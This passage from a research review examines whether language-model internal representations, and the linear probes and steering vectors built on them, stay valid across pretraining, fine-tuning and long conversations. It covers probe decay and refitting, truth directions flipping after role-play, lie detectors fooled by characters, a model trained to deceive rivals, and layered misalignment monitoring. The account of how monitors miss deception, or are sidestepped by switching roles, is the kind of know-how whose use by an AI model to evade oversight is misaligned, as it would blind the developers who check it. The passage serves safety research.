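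In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues presented evidence for a related idea in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They gave pictures to image networks and the captions to language models, then checked, for each picture and its caption, whether both models represented the same other pairs as most similar to it. The better a language model was at language, the more closely its similarities matched those of the image networks, although it had been trained only on text.

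The highest agreement was about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise. They also acknowledged that pictures and text don't contain all the same information, and that networks may resemble one another partly because their developers make similar choices.

Agreement of this kind wouldn't prevent re-encoding, because the comparison ignores rotations. Two networks could represent exactly the same things as similar and still need different probes. Convergence would limit changes of content, though, since a network that had already learned the best concepts would be unlikely to replace them.

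Akarsh Kumar and colleagues challenged this optimism in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025). They compared small networks that had evolved on a website, where people repeatedly chose the images they found interesting, with networks trained by gradient descent to draw the same pictures. In the evolved network for a picture of a skull, changing a single weight could open or close the mouth. The networks trained by gradient descent drew the same skull, but their internal representations were tangled, and single weights had no such meaning. Each of these networks draws only one picture, so they provide little evidence about what happens when a network has to predict a large part of the world. The two algorithms for addition modulo 113 are a similar counterexample from a narrow task.

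Even if large networks converge on common concepts, the concepts that matter most for safety may be exceptions. Any system that predicts the physical world well has to keep track of solid objects in some form, but it could probably make those predictions without distinguishing harm from help the way people do.

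## Representations tracked across pretraining and fine-tuning

Language models are a good test of premise 5 because some developers publish checkpoints from throughout a training run. A model first learns to predict the next word, a stage called pretraining. Developers then turn it into an assistant or adapt it to a task, usually by fine-tuning it on far fewer examples.

### One dictionary for several checkpoints

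Since separate dictionaries disagree even about an unchanged network, researchers follow features from one checkpoint to the next with a crosscoder, a single sparse autoencoder for all the checkpoints. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used crosscoders to study how three language models, each with about a billion weights, learned grammar. They ran the same text through every checkpoint c and recorded the activations x_c in a middle layer. The encoder adds up what it reads from all the checkpoints to get a single list f of feature strengths. Each checkpoint then has its own decoder, which rebuilds that checkpoint's activations from the shared list:

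f = ReLU(Σ E_c x_c + b)

x̂_c = D_c f + d_c

The sum runs over the checkpoints. Column i of D_c, written D_c,i, is the direction of feature i at checkpoint c. Training minimises

L = Σ ‖x_c − x̂_c‖² + Σ f_i ‖D_c,i‖

This loss is the sparse autoencoder's loss summed over the checkpoints, except that the penalty multiplies each feature's strength by the length of its direction.

A crosscoder can distinguish re-encoding from a change of content because a feature can have a different direction at each checkpoint. Suppose blueness lies along (1, 0) at an early checkpoint and along (0, 1) at a later one. A single feature with those two directions reconstructs blueness at both checkpoints, so the 90-degree turn is re-encoding. If the early checkpoint didn't represent blueness at all, the feature's direction there would have length 0, which would indicate a change of content.

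Researchers summarise this by dividing the length at the later checkpoint by the sum of the two lengths. The ratio is 0.5 for the rotated feature, 1 for a feature that is new at the later checkpoint, and 0 for one that has vanished.

The method can also give a false impression of change, because the penalty is the same for one shared feature as for two separate ones. If blueness has strength s, a shared feature with a direction of length 1 at each of two checkpoints adds 2s to the penalty. Two features that each have such a direction at only one checkpoint also add 2s in total. The crosscoder might therefore split a lasting feature into one that seems to vanish and another that seems to appear. The main limit on this splitting is the size of the dictionary, which has room for 16,384 features in this study.

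Bayazit and colleagues therefore also measured what each feature did. They gave the models the start of a sentence and compared the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect continuation, such as a plural and a singular verb after a plural subject:

m = log p(incorrect) − log p(correct)

If switching a feature off raises m, the feature was helping the model get the grammar right. The researchers estimated this effect for every feature at each checkpoint, then calculated each checkpoint's share of the feature's total effect.

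One study compared checkpoints of Pythia 1B after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. A feature for prepositions had 99% of its effect at the last checkpoint. A feature for compound nouns, especially in scientific writing, had all of its effect at the second checkpoint. A feature for the word "woman" had 55% of its effect at the first checkpoint, 10% at the second and 34% at the third. Over training, features for particular pieces of words, such as "-ans", tended to give way to features for more general grammatical categories.

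These figures describe how much the model used a feature for one kind of task. A feature with no effect at some checkpoint might still have been present in the activations, so the figures are better evidence that the model's use of features changed than that it lost concepts.

### Most of the change comes early

Bayazit and colleagues examined Pythia 1B's training up to 286 billion tokens. Between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, within the first 1.4% of that training, the model's accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from chance to more than 90%, and its activations changed sharply. Its accuracy then stayed about the same for the rest of the training they examined.

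In OLMo 1B, accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but the activations were still changing at 3 trillion. BLOOM 1B, a multilingual model, showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. These changes were measured by the overall similarity of the activations, which can't distinguish a change in content from a change in how the same content is encoded. Pythia's feature for prepositions suggests that some of the late change was in content, unless the crosscoder had split an older feature in two.

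A model's outputs can also make a concept seem to arrive later than it does. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, studied the readout, the matrix that turns a model's final activations into a score for every word. The score for word v is the dot product of the activations h with that word's row w_v in the matrix. Between two checkpoints it changes by

Δh·w_v + h·Δw_v + Δh·Δw_v

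The first term comes from a change in the activations, the second from a change in the readout, and the third from both changing together. Someone who sees only the model's answers can't tell the three terms apart.

After 1,000 training steps, Pythia 1B continued "The keys to the cabinet" with "is". When He and colleagues combined the same activations with the readout from the end of training, the preferred word was "are". The activations already encoded that the subject was plural, but the early readout didn't produce the right verb. Linear probes on the activations confirmed that the model encoded whether a subject was singular or plural before its answers showed it.

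He and colleagues followed the readout through 32 checkpoints with a crosscoder trained on weights rather than activations. In three Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion weights, the readout reorganised most strongly between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through pretraining. In OLMo-2-7B, the peak also came within the first few percent. They then trained small models from scratch, varying only the readout's learning rate. A higher rate shortened the delay between a concept appearing in the activations and appearing in the answers, while the final loss stayed almost the same. Some apparently sudden arrivals of a concept are therefore changes in how the model expresses it.

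The algorithm a circuit carries out seems to be more stable during training than the set of parts that carry it out. In 2024 Curt Tigges and colleagues traced circuits for several simple tasks through the training of Pythia models of different sizes. The attention heads (the components that move information from one word to another) that did a given job could change, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. Tigges and colleagues caution that scores for attention heads calculated through the readout mix changes in the heads with changes in the readout. If the finding holds, a description of the algorithm stays accurate for longer than a list of the parts, but switching off a part still requires the list.

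Representations in these models change quickly at first and then keep changing slowly, so the change is less constant than premise 5 implies. However, most of the evidence is about grammar, which models probably learn early because it helps them predict text. A rarer or more difficult concept, such as misleading a tester, could form long after grammar has stabilized.

### Probes that stop working

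Developers can use a probe to monitor a trained model, for example for harmful requests, but they often train the model further.

Dingeto tested how further training affects the accuracy of a fixed probe. Accuracy fell to near chance within 1,500 steps in all three runs, which probably used the small transformers he had trained on simple stories. He also applied probes to networks that differed from the original only in their random seed, and the probes recovered no information in any of the six pairs.

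The information was still present in all nine cases. To recover it, Dingeto ran about 7,000 inputs through both networks of each pair and fitted an affine map, which has the form

old activations ≈ A × new activations + c

The matrix A can rotate, stretch and mix directions, and c shifts everything by a fixed amount. Fitting the map doesn't require labels, because each input provides a matching pair of activations. With the map applied, the old probes worked as well as they had originally. A map that could only rotate the activations recovered about half of the loss. Almost complete recovery required changes beyond rotation in 16 to 64 dimensions. The change in a transformer is therefore more complex than the rotation in the two-layer linear network, but it still re-encodes the probed information.

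Another of Dingeto's experiments shows a change in what the representations contain. It started from the Pythia-160M model trained with an extra task that kept chosen words readable. A newly fitted probe could identify, with 99% accuracy, which of 64 words had appeared eight positions earlier. He then continued training without the extra task and fitted a new probe at each stage. Accuracy fell to 32% after 250 steps and 17% after 2,000, compared with 12% to 15% in a model that had never had the extra task.

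Realigning the old probe could not fix this, because even new probes failed. The information was either gone or no longer readable by a linear probe. Running the extra task at every tenth step kept accuracy at 89%. Further training removed information that the model had kept only because the developer rewarded it. It didn't erase information in general, since words that the task had never covered remained about as readable as before.

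In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested more typical updates on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. He used probes to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information, and requests that a model ought to refuse. He measured the probes by AUC, the ranking score that AxBench used for detection, where guessing gives 0.5. He counted a fall of at least 0.05 as large.

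Quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, hardly affected the probes. Large falls in AUC occurred in 1.9% of the 840 cases, and no probe dropped below 0.70. Fine-tuning caused large falls in 43% of cases with LoRA and 54% with QLoRA, which fine-tunes a quantised model. In both groups, 14% of probes ended with an AUC below 0.70. Probes that Duan retrained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the change was again mostly re-encoding.

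Across all the updates, 57% of the probes for private information had large drops in performance, compared with only 8% of the probes for requests that a model should refuse. The latter stayed comparatively stable when a model was fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests. Training that changes a behaviour therefore doesn't necessarily make a probe for that behaviour outdated.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) fine-tuned Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B while repeatedly refitting probes for harmful text. The direction of the refitted probes turned by up to about 90 degrees within 50 steps, the largest rotation on record here. New probes trained from scratch on the resulting models still had AUCs of 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before. This is also re-encoding, but the training signal came from the probes, so ordinary fine-tuning may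 cause much less rotation.

### Probes that go on working

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) found that linear probes worked almost as well after the models had much more training. He fitted probes for unsafe requests to four base models, which had only been pretrained and had between 7 and 32 billion weights. He then applied the probes unchanged to two successors of each base model: the developer's chat model and a distilled model, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples produced with its reasoning model R1.

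In each model, Tsatsos measured the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one. This direction had turned by 31 to 35 degrees in the distilled models and 17 to 34 degrees in the chat models. Changes in the probes' AUC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and from −0.015 to +0.053 on a second set of prompts. In XSTest, safe and unsafe requests contain the same alarming words.

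Distillation rotated the safety direction and 38 other directions by comparable amounts. Tsatsos measured the others in the same way, using differences that had nothing to do with safety, such as whether a prompt was long or began with "How".

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) at first seems to show even greater stability. Chopra fine-tuned all the weights of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, separately on four tasks, with up to 2,000 examples each. The cosine similarity between the activations before and after fine-tuning stayed at 0.96 or above in all three layers tested.

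Chopra passed activations from the original and fine-tuned models through a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model. After fine-tuning on logical inference, the similarity between the two models' feature strengths was 0.874 in layer 7 but only 0.557 in layer 22. Some of the features that changed had no obvious connection with the task.

Earlier results for dictionaries are mixed as well. Tsatsos describes a 2024 experiment in which a dictionary trained on the base version of Mistral 7B preserved 98.85% of the chat version's predictive performance, almost the same share as a dictionary trained on the chat version. A dictionary for an early 2-billion-weight Gemma model transferred poorly. In a 2026 comparison of several model families, base dictionaries reconstructed the chat models' activations 7% to 8% worse, and their features activated in different patterns.

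### The same information with a different answer

Later training can also change a model's answers without much changing what it represents about a text. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models with the assistants developers made from them by post-training. One task was to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the two the wrong way round. On average, post-training made the answers worse.

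Post-training had the opposite effect on a second task, judging whether statements containing a negation were true. Probes on every model's representations could distinguish true statements from false ones almost perfectly, even in several base models that answered badly but improved to answer well after post-training.

Laubrock then exchanged activations between checkpoints to find where the difference lay. Each position in a prompt has its own activations, so those for the text can be exchanged separately from those for the question and other words that follow it. From about the middle layers onwards, exchanging the activations for the words after the text transferred the change in the answers, but exchanging those for the text itself did not. In earlier layers, the text's activations also contributed, strongly in one of the four models in which he traced the judgements about negation.

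In these experiments, most of the content represented at the text's positions stayed the same, but post-training changed how later positions used it. This kind of readout spans many layers, not just the final matrix that He and colleagues studied. The result is reassuring for someone using a probe to monitor what the model represents about the text, but less so for someone trying to predict the model's answer, because the answer can change while the probe's reading stays correct.

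### Why the results differ

The table sets out the results on later training. The last column gives the most likely kind of change.

| Study and models | Training | Amount | Where measured | Result | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dingeto, small transformers | More training | 1,500 steps | Middle layer | Old probes near chance, affine map restores them | Re-encoding |
| Dingeto, Pythia-160M | More training without the extra task | 2,000 steps | Layer 6, new probes | Accuracy falls from 99% to 17% | Content |
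| Duan, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA and QLoRA | Small add-on sets of weights | End of the chat prompt, six layers | Large falls in 43% to 54% of cases | Mostly re-encoding |
| *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B | Fine-tuning on the probes' scores | 50 steps | Layer 19, refitted probes | Rotation of up to about 90°, new probes still work | Re-encoding |
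| Tsatsos, four models with 7 to 32 billion weights | Distillation or the developer's chat training | 800,000 examples for distillation | Last eight tokens of the prompt, best layer | Rotation of 17° to 35°, AUC almost unchanged on XSTest | Mild re-encoding |
| Chopra, Gemma 3 1B | Full fine-tuning | Up to 2,000 examples | Layers 7, 13 and 22 | Activations at least 0.96 similar, features as low as 0.557 | Undetermined |
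| Laubrock, six base models | Post-training | The developers' full process | Text and the positions after it | Information stays, answers change | Content at the text mostly kept, its use changed |

The amount of training explains surprisingly little of the damage to probes. Training on DeepSeek's 800,000 examples damaged Tsatsos's probes less than training small LoRA adapters damaged many of Duan's. The learning rate, the size of the model and what the training rewards probably matter too, but no study in the table varied each of these in turn while holding the others fixed.

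Duan and Tsatsos disagree less than their headline figures suggest. Duan's most stable probe was the one for requests that a model should refuse, with a median loss of AUC of only 0.005. It used prompts from XSTest, as Tsatsos did. Most of Duan's large falls in AUC came from the other three kinds of probe, which Tsatsos didn't test.

Tsatsos and Duan also read representations at different positions. Tsatsos gave the models plain prompts and averaged over the last eight tokens of the text. Duan put the prompts into the models' chat format and read the last position, after the user's words. Laubrock's results suggest that post-training changes representations more at the positions after a text than within it. This could be another reason Duan's probes went out of date more often, but nobody has tested it by running both methods on the same models.

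High similarity between whole activations is weak evidence of stability. Suppose a layer with two neurons produces (10, 1) for blue objects and (10, −1) for red ones, and training then swaps the two patterns. The cosine similarity between the old and new activations for blue is 0.98, yet a probe trained before the swap now gets every colour wrong. The large first number is the same for all objects, so it raises the similarity but carries no information about colour. Tsatsos notes that a few very large values dominate such comparisons in language models.

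Comparing autoencoder features can exaggerate how much a model's representations have changed. A feature's strength is zero until the activation reaches a threshold, so a small shift in the activation can switch the feature on or off. Chopra didn't train a new dictionary or new probes after fine-tuning, so his results can't show whether the model had lost or changed any distinctions.

Rotation, for its part, does little harm until the angle is large. If the two classes form round clouds of equal size, and the only change is that the direction between them turns by an angle θ away from the probe, the new AUC is

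Φ(cos θ × Φ⁻¹(old AUC))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probe with an AUC of 0.90 falls to 0.87 after a rotation of 30 degrees, to 0.74 after 60 degrees and to 0.50 after 90 degrees. The small losses that Tsatsos found at 30 degrees are therefore compatible with complete failure at 90. His probes on the distilled models did even better than this formula predicts, perhaps because some of the rotation was in directions that the probes ignore.

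The angles in the table aren't directly comparable. Tsatsos measured the direction between the averages of two classes, while the 90-degree figure comes from the weights of fitted probes. In a space with thousands of dimensions, many directions can separate two classes about equally well, so a refitted probe may rotate more than the representation does.

A probe can also become less useful as a monitor even when its AUC barely changes, because AUC measures only how well the probe ranks examples, and a monitor needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Tsatsos's base-model probes raised false alarms on 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. On the distilled models, the same probes did so on 38% to 68%, although their AUC on that set of prompts had barely fallen or, in two models, had risen. Duan's probes for harmful requests lost a median of only 0.024 in AUC. But with false alarms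 limited to 1% of harmless prompts, the share of harmful prompts they caught fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

### When to refit a tool and what it takes

These results suggest retesting probes when a model changes, rather than on a fixed timetable. While the weights stay fixed, drift is no reason to replace a probe, and after quantisation a quick check is probably enough. Duan recommends retesting every probe by default after any fine-tuning. He found that information available before an update, such as the type of update and the properties of the original probe, helped predict which probes would fail, so developers can start with the ones most likely to fail. Testing only the probes related to the new training material could miss failures, since narrow training can have broad effects, as it did in emergent misalignment.

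If a model keeps training, its probes have to be checked at intervals shorter than the time they take to decay. Dingeto's probes became useless within 1,500 steps, so a check every few hundred steps would have been sensible for his networks. A model that is trained more gently might need checks much less often. Developers can find a suitable interval by testing the old probe at successive checkpoints and refitting it when its performance falls below a chosen level.

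Refitting with an affine map requires the following:

- a copy of the old model, or activations saved from it,
- a few thousand texts to run through both versions,
- and an ordinary least-squares fit to find A and c.

A layer with 4,096 dimensions has 4,097 unknown numbers for each dimension of the map, so the fit needs at least that many independent pairs of activations unless the researcher adds further assumptions. This is a small job compared with training the model. The repaired monitor also costs no more to run, because the map can be absorbed into the probe. If the old probe computed w·h + b, the new one computes

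w·(A h′ + c) + b = (Aᵀw)·h′ + (w·c + b)

which is again a single set of weights and an offset. In Duan's tests, realignment without labels repaired all 111 probes that needed it.

Replacing a whole dictionary takes more work. Bayazit and colleagues trained each crosscoder on 400 million tokens. Researchers could instead put an affine map in front of an old dictionary, but they would then see only the features it already contained. Finding newer ones requires new training.

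These methods undermine the conclusion that meanderingmoose draws from premise 5, at least for the models tested. Representations changed enough to make some tools useless, but where the change was a re-encoding, researchers could update the tools far faster than the model had learned.

A change in what the representations encode is harder to deal with. An affine map can't restore lost information, and because it translates new activations into the old concepts, a realigned probe misses any distinction the model learned after the probe was trained.

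Fitting the map doesn't require labels, but checking that it worked and choosing a new threshold do. Labelled examples of harmful requests are easy to collect, but examples of a model secretly planning to deceive its developers are hard to collect, so a probe for such planning could go out of date without developers having a reliable way to tell.

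## Representations that change within one conversation

Even when a model's weights are fixed, the word "yes" can produce very different activations on the tenth turn of a conversation than on the first. Developers who retest their probes only when the weights change would miss this difference.

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that even irrelevant text could shift a statement's position along directions that seemed to mark truth. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a much larger effect. They showed that true and false answers can swap places within a few turns.

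### Measuring "factuality"

The team mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. They assembled yes/no questions and balanced them so that neither word was a clue to the truth. They gave the model each question with each answer already filled in, and recorded the activations while it read the "yes" or "no". They then fitted a probe to separate true answers from false ones, using 90% of the general questions and keeping the rest for testing. The probe's direction is their "factuality" direction, and they summarised its performance with a margin score:

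margin = sum over all questions of (score of the true answer − score of the false answer)

Suppose the question is whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and the probe gives "no" a score of 3 and "yes" a score of −2. The question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 and 2, the question adds −3 instead. A negative margin means that the probe still separates the answers but mostly gives wrong answers the higher score.

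### From opposite day to chakras

In the first experiment, a user announced that it was opposite day, and the model's scripted replies to two questions were false. By the end of this short exchange, the margin for basic science facts was negative, and a direction for ethics had flipped too. The probe had apparently learned to identify the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one.

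Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the general questions to the probe's training data, still labelled by truth. The new probe had to work whether or not the model was supposed to answer truthfully, and they used it for all later conversations.

Two conversations that Gemma had not written were replayed to it as though it had just taken part in them. One was a published conversation about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Throughout both, the probe rated correct answers to general factual questions as more factual than incorrect ones, by roughly the same margin. For questions about the topic of the conversation, the ranking reversed. For example, the probe at first rated it more factual for the model to deny having subjective experiences than to claim them, but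 later did the opposite. People can dispute the right answer to that question, so the chakras conversation is the clearer test.

The model's own answers changed in a similar way. The table gives the percentage that were correct.

| Questions | Empty prompt | After opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
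| What the model is | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

The representations changed in much the same way when the researchers repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation but let Gemma write its own replies instead of following a script. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing.

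Science-fiction stories had a much weaker effect. A story about a civilisation inside the sun left the model's representations almost unchanged, and one about a language model becoming conscious changed them somewhat more. Text about a strange idea evidently changes them less than a conversation in which the model has defended the idea.

The shift was also partly reversible. The researchers added a turn to the chakras conversation in which the user revealed that the exchange had been an evaluation and the model criticised its earlier replies. The margin for chakra questions then rose substantially but stayed below zero.

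### How far the result extends

The flips appeared in every layer where the probe could reliably classify general facts, from about layer 24 onwards. The researchers chose the layer for their main results partly by how well the probe performed in the test conversations, which may have made general facts look more stable than they are. They also tried contrast-consistent search, a method for finding a truth direction without labels. After the conversations, it often did worse than chance on questions about the topic and on general facts.

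The changes were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 and slight in the 4-billion-weight version. This could be an effect of size, or the smallest model may be worse at using a long context. Representations in Qwen3 14B, a model from another developer, also flipped on opposite day. The researchers couldn't test it on the consciousness conversation because it answered only 52% of those questions correctly even with an empty prompt.

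Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they used few conversations and few concepts. Asking a question might itself change the role the model is playing. They read the activations after the answer had appeared, so they couldn't show that these representations caused the answer. They also don't know what mechanism produces the flips.

### Steering that reverses

The steering experiment used a separate direction, fitted just before the model answered. With no earlier conversation in the prompt, adding this vector pushed the model towards "yes" on any question. After the chakras conversation, the same vector pushed it towards "no" on questions about chakras, while its effect on questions about consciousness was similar to before. A successful test in one long conversation therefore doesn't guarantee the same effect in another.

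*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) offers a partial explanation of why the effect of steering depends on context. It treats examples in the prompt and steering as two ways of changing the same belief in the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, behaviour followed an S-shaped curve as the number of examples grew, and steering shifted the curve. The same steering vector could therefore have little effect when the context strongly favours one behaviour and a large effect when the model is close to switching. This explains changes in the size of the effect better than reversals of its direction.

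### Structure learned from the prompt

Context can also rearrange concepts that have nothing to do with truth. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a grid. They then gave Llama 3.1 8B a long list of words produced by wandering from neighbour to neighbour. With enough of this text, the model's average activations for the words formed a similar grid. To measure this, the researchers added up the squared distances between the activations of neighbouring words:

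energy = Σ ‖h(word) − h(neighbour)‖²

The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model became good at predicting valid next words. This suggests that the new layout helps the model do the task.

Llama normally represents the days of the week in a circle. When Park and colleagues taught it a scrambled order, the usual circle remained in the two directions of greatest variation, and the new order appeared in the next two.

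David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, got the opposite result by stating the new order as a rule. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the layout of the days in a 31-billion-weight Gemma model matched the stated order at 0.87 and the usual order at −0.03. When they replaced the activations for one day with those for another, the model gave the day that followed the replacement day in the new order.

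The two studies conflict less than they seem to. David and Fomin read the activations at the end of the prompt, and found that those at the day's own name still followed the usual order. Park and colleagues read them at the names. A researcher can therefore find both the old structure and the new one in the same prompt, depending on which position they read. Model size also matters, since Llama 3.1 8B didn't form the new layout at all in David and Fomin's tests.

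### A change of truth or a change of role

The flips in Gemma have two possible explanations. The model's representation of truth may have changed, so that after the conversation about chakras the network treats its claims as true. Or the probe may have tracked what the model's current character would assert, while the truth stayed readable along some other direction. A better probe could solve the problem in the second case, but in the first the model's activations might no longer contain the information the probe needs.

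Lampinen and colleagues favour the role-play explanation. The swings during the two-sided argument support it, because a model is unlikely to revise its view of consciousness every time the speaker changes. Conversations that Gemma didn't write have a similar effect, which also supports this explanation.

Training the probe on opposite day doesn't rule out the possibility that its direction represents what the *character believes*. Someone playing opposite day knows the right answer and says the reverse, so a direction for the character's beliefs would still separate right answers from wrong ones. It would also flip once the character believes in chakras.

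In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested for this confusion. In one test, the model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13 but may answer either way. On Gemma 3 27B, the model in the chakras experiment, one probe based on earlier work had an AUC of 0.000 on such questions, meaning it ranked the character's false belief above the truth every time.

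They also had models play flat-earthers, medieval physicians and other characters who deny established facts. In the hardest version, they placed both the true and the false answer after the instruction to play the character. One earlier probe's score fell from 0.98 to 0.20 on Gemma 3. The researchers then trained a new probe on simple facts, including questions where the instructions demanded the wrong answer. It scored 0.90 on Gemma 3 and at least 0.97 on two other models. The new probe could therefore still detect what the ordinary assistant would call true while the model played someone who denied it, though it did less well with some fictional characters (0.69 for a wizard from Harry Potter on Gemma 3).

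This supports the role-play explanation, but von Klinski and colleagues tested only single exchanges. Their extra training questions closely resemble the opposite-day examples that failed to protect Lampinen and colleagues' probe. Either long conversations change representations more than a one-line instruction does, or other details of the probes matter. Running the new probe on the chakras conversation would help show which explanation is right.

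Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows why a flipped probe can't settle the matter by itself. In his game, the model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should tell it truthfully to an ally but give a rival the opposite. With allies, the truth and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those cases could be reading either. With rivals they are always opposite, which means that

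AUC for the truth + AUC for the required answer = 1

In a Gemma 2 model trained to deceive rivals about a bit, one probe had an AUC of 0.006 for the bit's true value, so it detected the required lie almost perfectly. A second probe, trained on both allies and rivals, had an AUC of 1.000 for the true value on the same activations. However, the prompt had stated the bit, so the second probe may have read a stored copy of it. In a harder version where the model had to work out the bit, a probe could still recover it from later layers, but that model deceived rivals less reliably.

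Lampinen and colleagues kept one probe fixed as the conversation went on, so the flips reflect a change in the activations. They did not compare it with a probe refitted inside the conversation, on examples where the truth and the character's view differ. If the refitted probe still recovered the truth on new questions about the topic, the activations would still contain that information. If many such probes failed, it would be more plausible that the content had changed.

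Behaviour can provide separate evidence. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, challenged models that had made false claims ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree.") and asked questions whose answers depended on those claims. Versions of Llama 3.3 70B fine-tuned to play historical figures defended the figures' false beliefs 14% of the time and reasoned from them 35% of the time. A version with emergent misalignment defended its false claims 56% of the time and reasoned from them 82% of the time, and its truth representation had also shifted much more. Prompted role-play changed what the model said but hardly changed its truth representation. Applying both tests after the chakras conversation would show whether Gemma relies on the claims or drops them when challenged.

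*Telling FIBS* (2026) first asks the model each question ten times in a neutral setting and keeps only the questions that the model always answers the same way. It then adds a hint that makes the model change its answer. The neutral answers show what the model would normally say, so the researchers don't have to assume that it knows the correct answer.

### Monitors and steering vectors fitted on short prompts

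A developer might check a truth monitor halfway through a conversation by asking the model a few questions about general facts. In the chakras conversation, the monitor would pass this check and still be wrong about chakras, so the test questions have to be about the subject of the conversation. After fine-tuning, many probes can be repaired with a map from new activations to old ones. That repair wouldn't help much here if the developer fitted the map to general facts, because the representations of those facts had hardly changed.

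Fitting the monitor in another layer does not solve the problem either. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) compared truth directions with and without added context in four models of 3 to 12 billion weights. The directions were most similar in the middle layers but never coincided. Text that contradicted what a model had learned in training rotated the directions more than text that agreed with it.

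Developers can copy a claim about the world into an empty prompt and run the probe there, since the weights haven't changed. This doesn't work for a plan that exists only in the conversation, which is the more worrying case.

A second monitor could watch for changes of role. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction that tracks how closely a model keeps to its usual assistant character, and finds that models can drift along it in some natural conversations. A large drift could warn developers that they are using their truth probe outside the conditions they fitted it for, but they would first have to check that the two are correlated. Tracking roles also matters because a model could deceive people by switching to a character who doesn't know the truth, as *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) points out. A lie detector might miss this because the character wouldn't be lying.

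*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows a related weakness in standard sparse autoencoders, a type of feature dictionary, which treat each position in a text as independent of the others. In the language models studied, the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variation in an activation. The paper's alternative splits each activation into a part that is predictable from the earlier text and a part that is new. In dialogues, the predictable part followed the exchange between user and assistant smoothly. This split might help researchers separate a slowly changing role from the current claim, but it wouldn't by itself show which claims are true.

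These changes are easier to study than drift during training. The fixed weights determine how the activations depend on the text, so researchers can replay a conversation, change one turn and measure how the activations differ. An accurate description of how context sets a representation would stay valid as long as the weights stayed the same, even though the representation kept changing. Premise 5 does not account for this possibility.

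Without such an account, developers have to test a steering vector at several points in realistic conversations and check both the direction and the strength of its effect. Otherwise, a vector meant to make a model more cautious could make it less cautious in the long conversations where caution matters most.

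## What deployed AI systems show

Companies that offer language models control them mostly from outside. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists three safeguards: alignment (training the model to avoid harmful or unauthorised actions), monitoring, and security measures that limit what the model can reach. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company relies mainly on monitoring and sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) during training, and alignment matters more once employees and customers use the model.

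| Method | What the developer does | Knowledge of the inside it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Rewards wanted behaviour and penalises unwanted behaviour | None beyond the recipe |
| Instructions | Gives the model rules to read before the user's request | None |
| Monitoring of text and actions | Has other models look for signs of deception or unauthorised access | None |
| Activation probes | Trains classifiers to flag suspicious patterns in the activations | Where the relevant information can be read |
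| Access limits | Cuts the model off from networks, or reserves risky abilities for approved users | None |
| Withheld release | Keeps the model back until it meets a standard | None |

Activation probes are the clearest example of knowledge about a model's internals in routine use. *AI safety at the frontier* (2026), a review of recent papers, describes systems at Anthropic and Google DeepMind in which probes that need little compute screen traffic and pass suspicious cases to a language model. Anthropic's probes screen for help with chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, and DeepMind's screen for cyberattacks. Both systems target misuse by users rather than misbehavior by the model itself.

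OpenAI also uses probes for the second problem. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring, starting with probes set to miss little, even if they raise many false alarms. A language model then reviews the flagged cases, and AI agents investigate whatever still looks suspicious. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), the company is still checking whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends a random 5% of the unflagged activity to the language model for review.

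If the probes miss a harmful episode, the random sample has a 1 in 20 chance of including it. If the probes miss 14 such episodes, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. Random sampling can therefore reveal repeated behavior, but it offers little protection against a single serious event.

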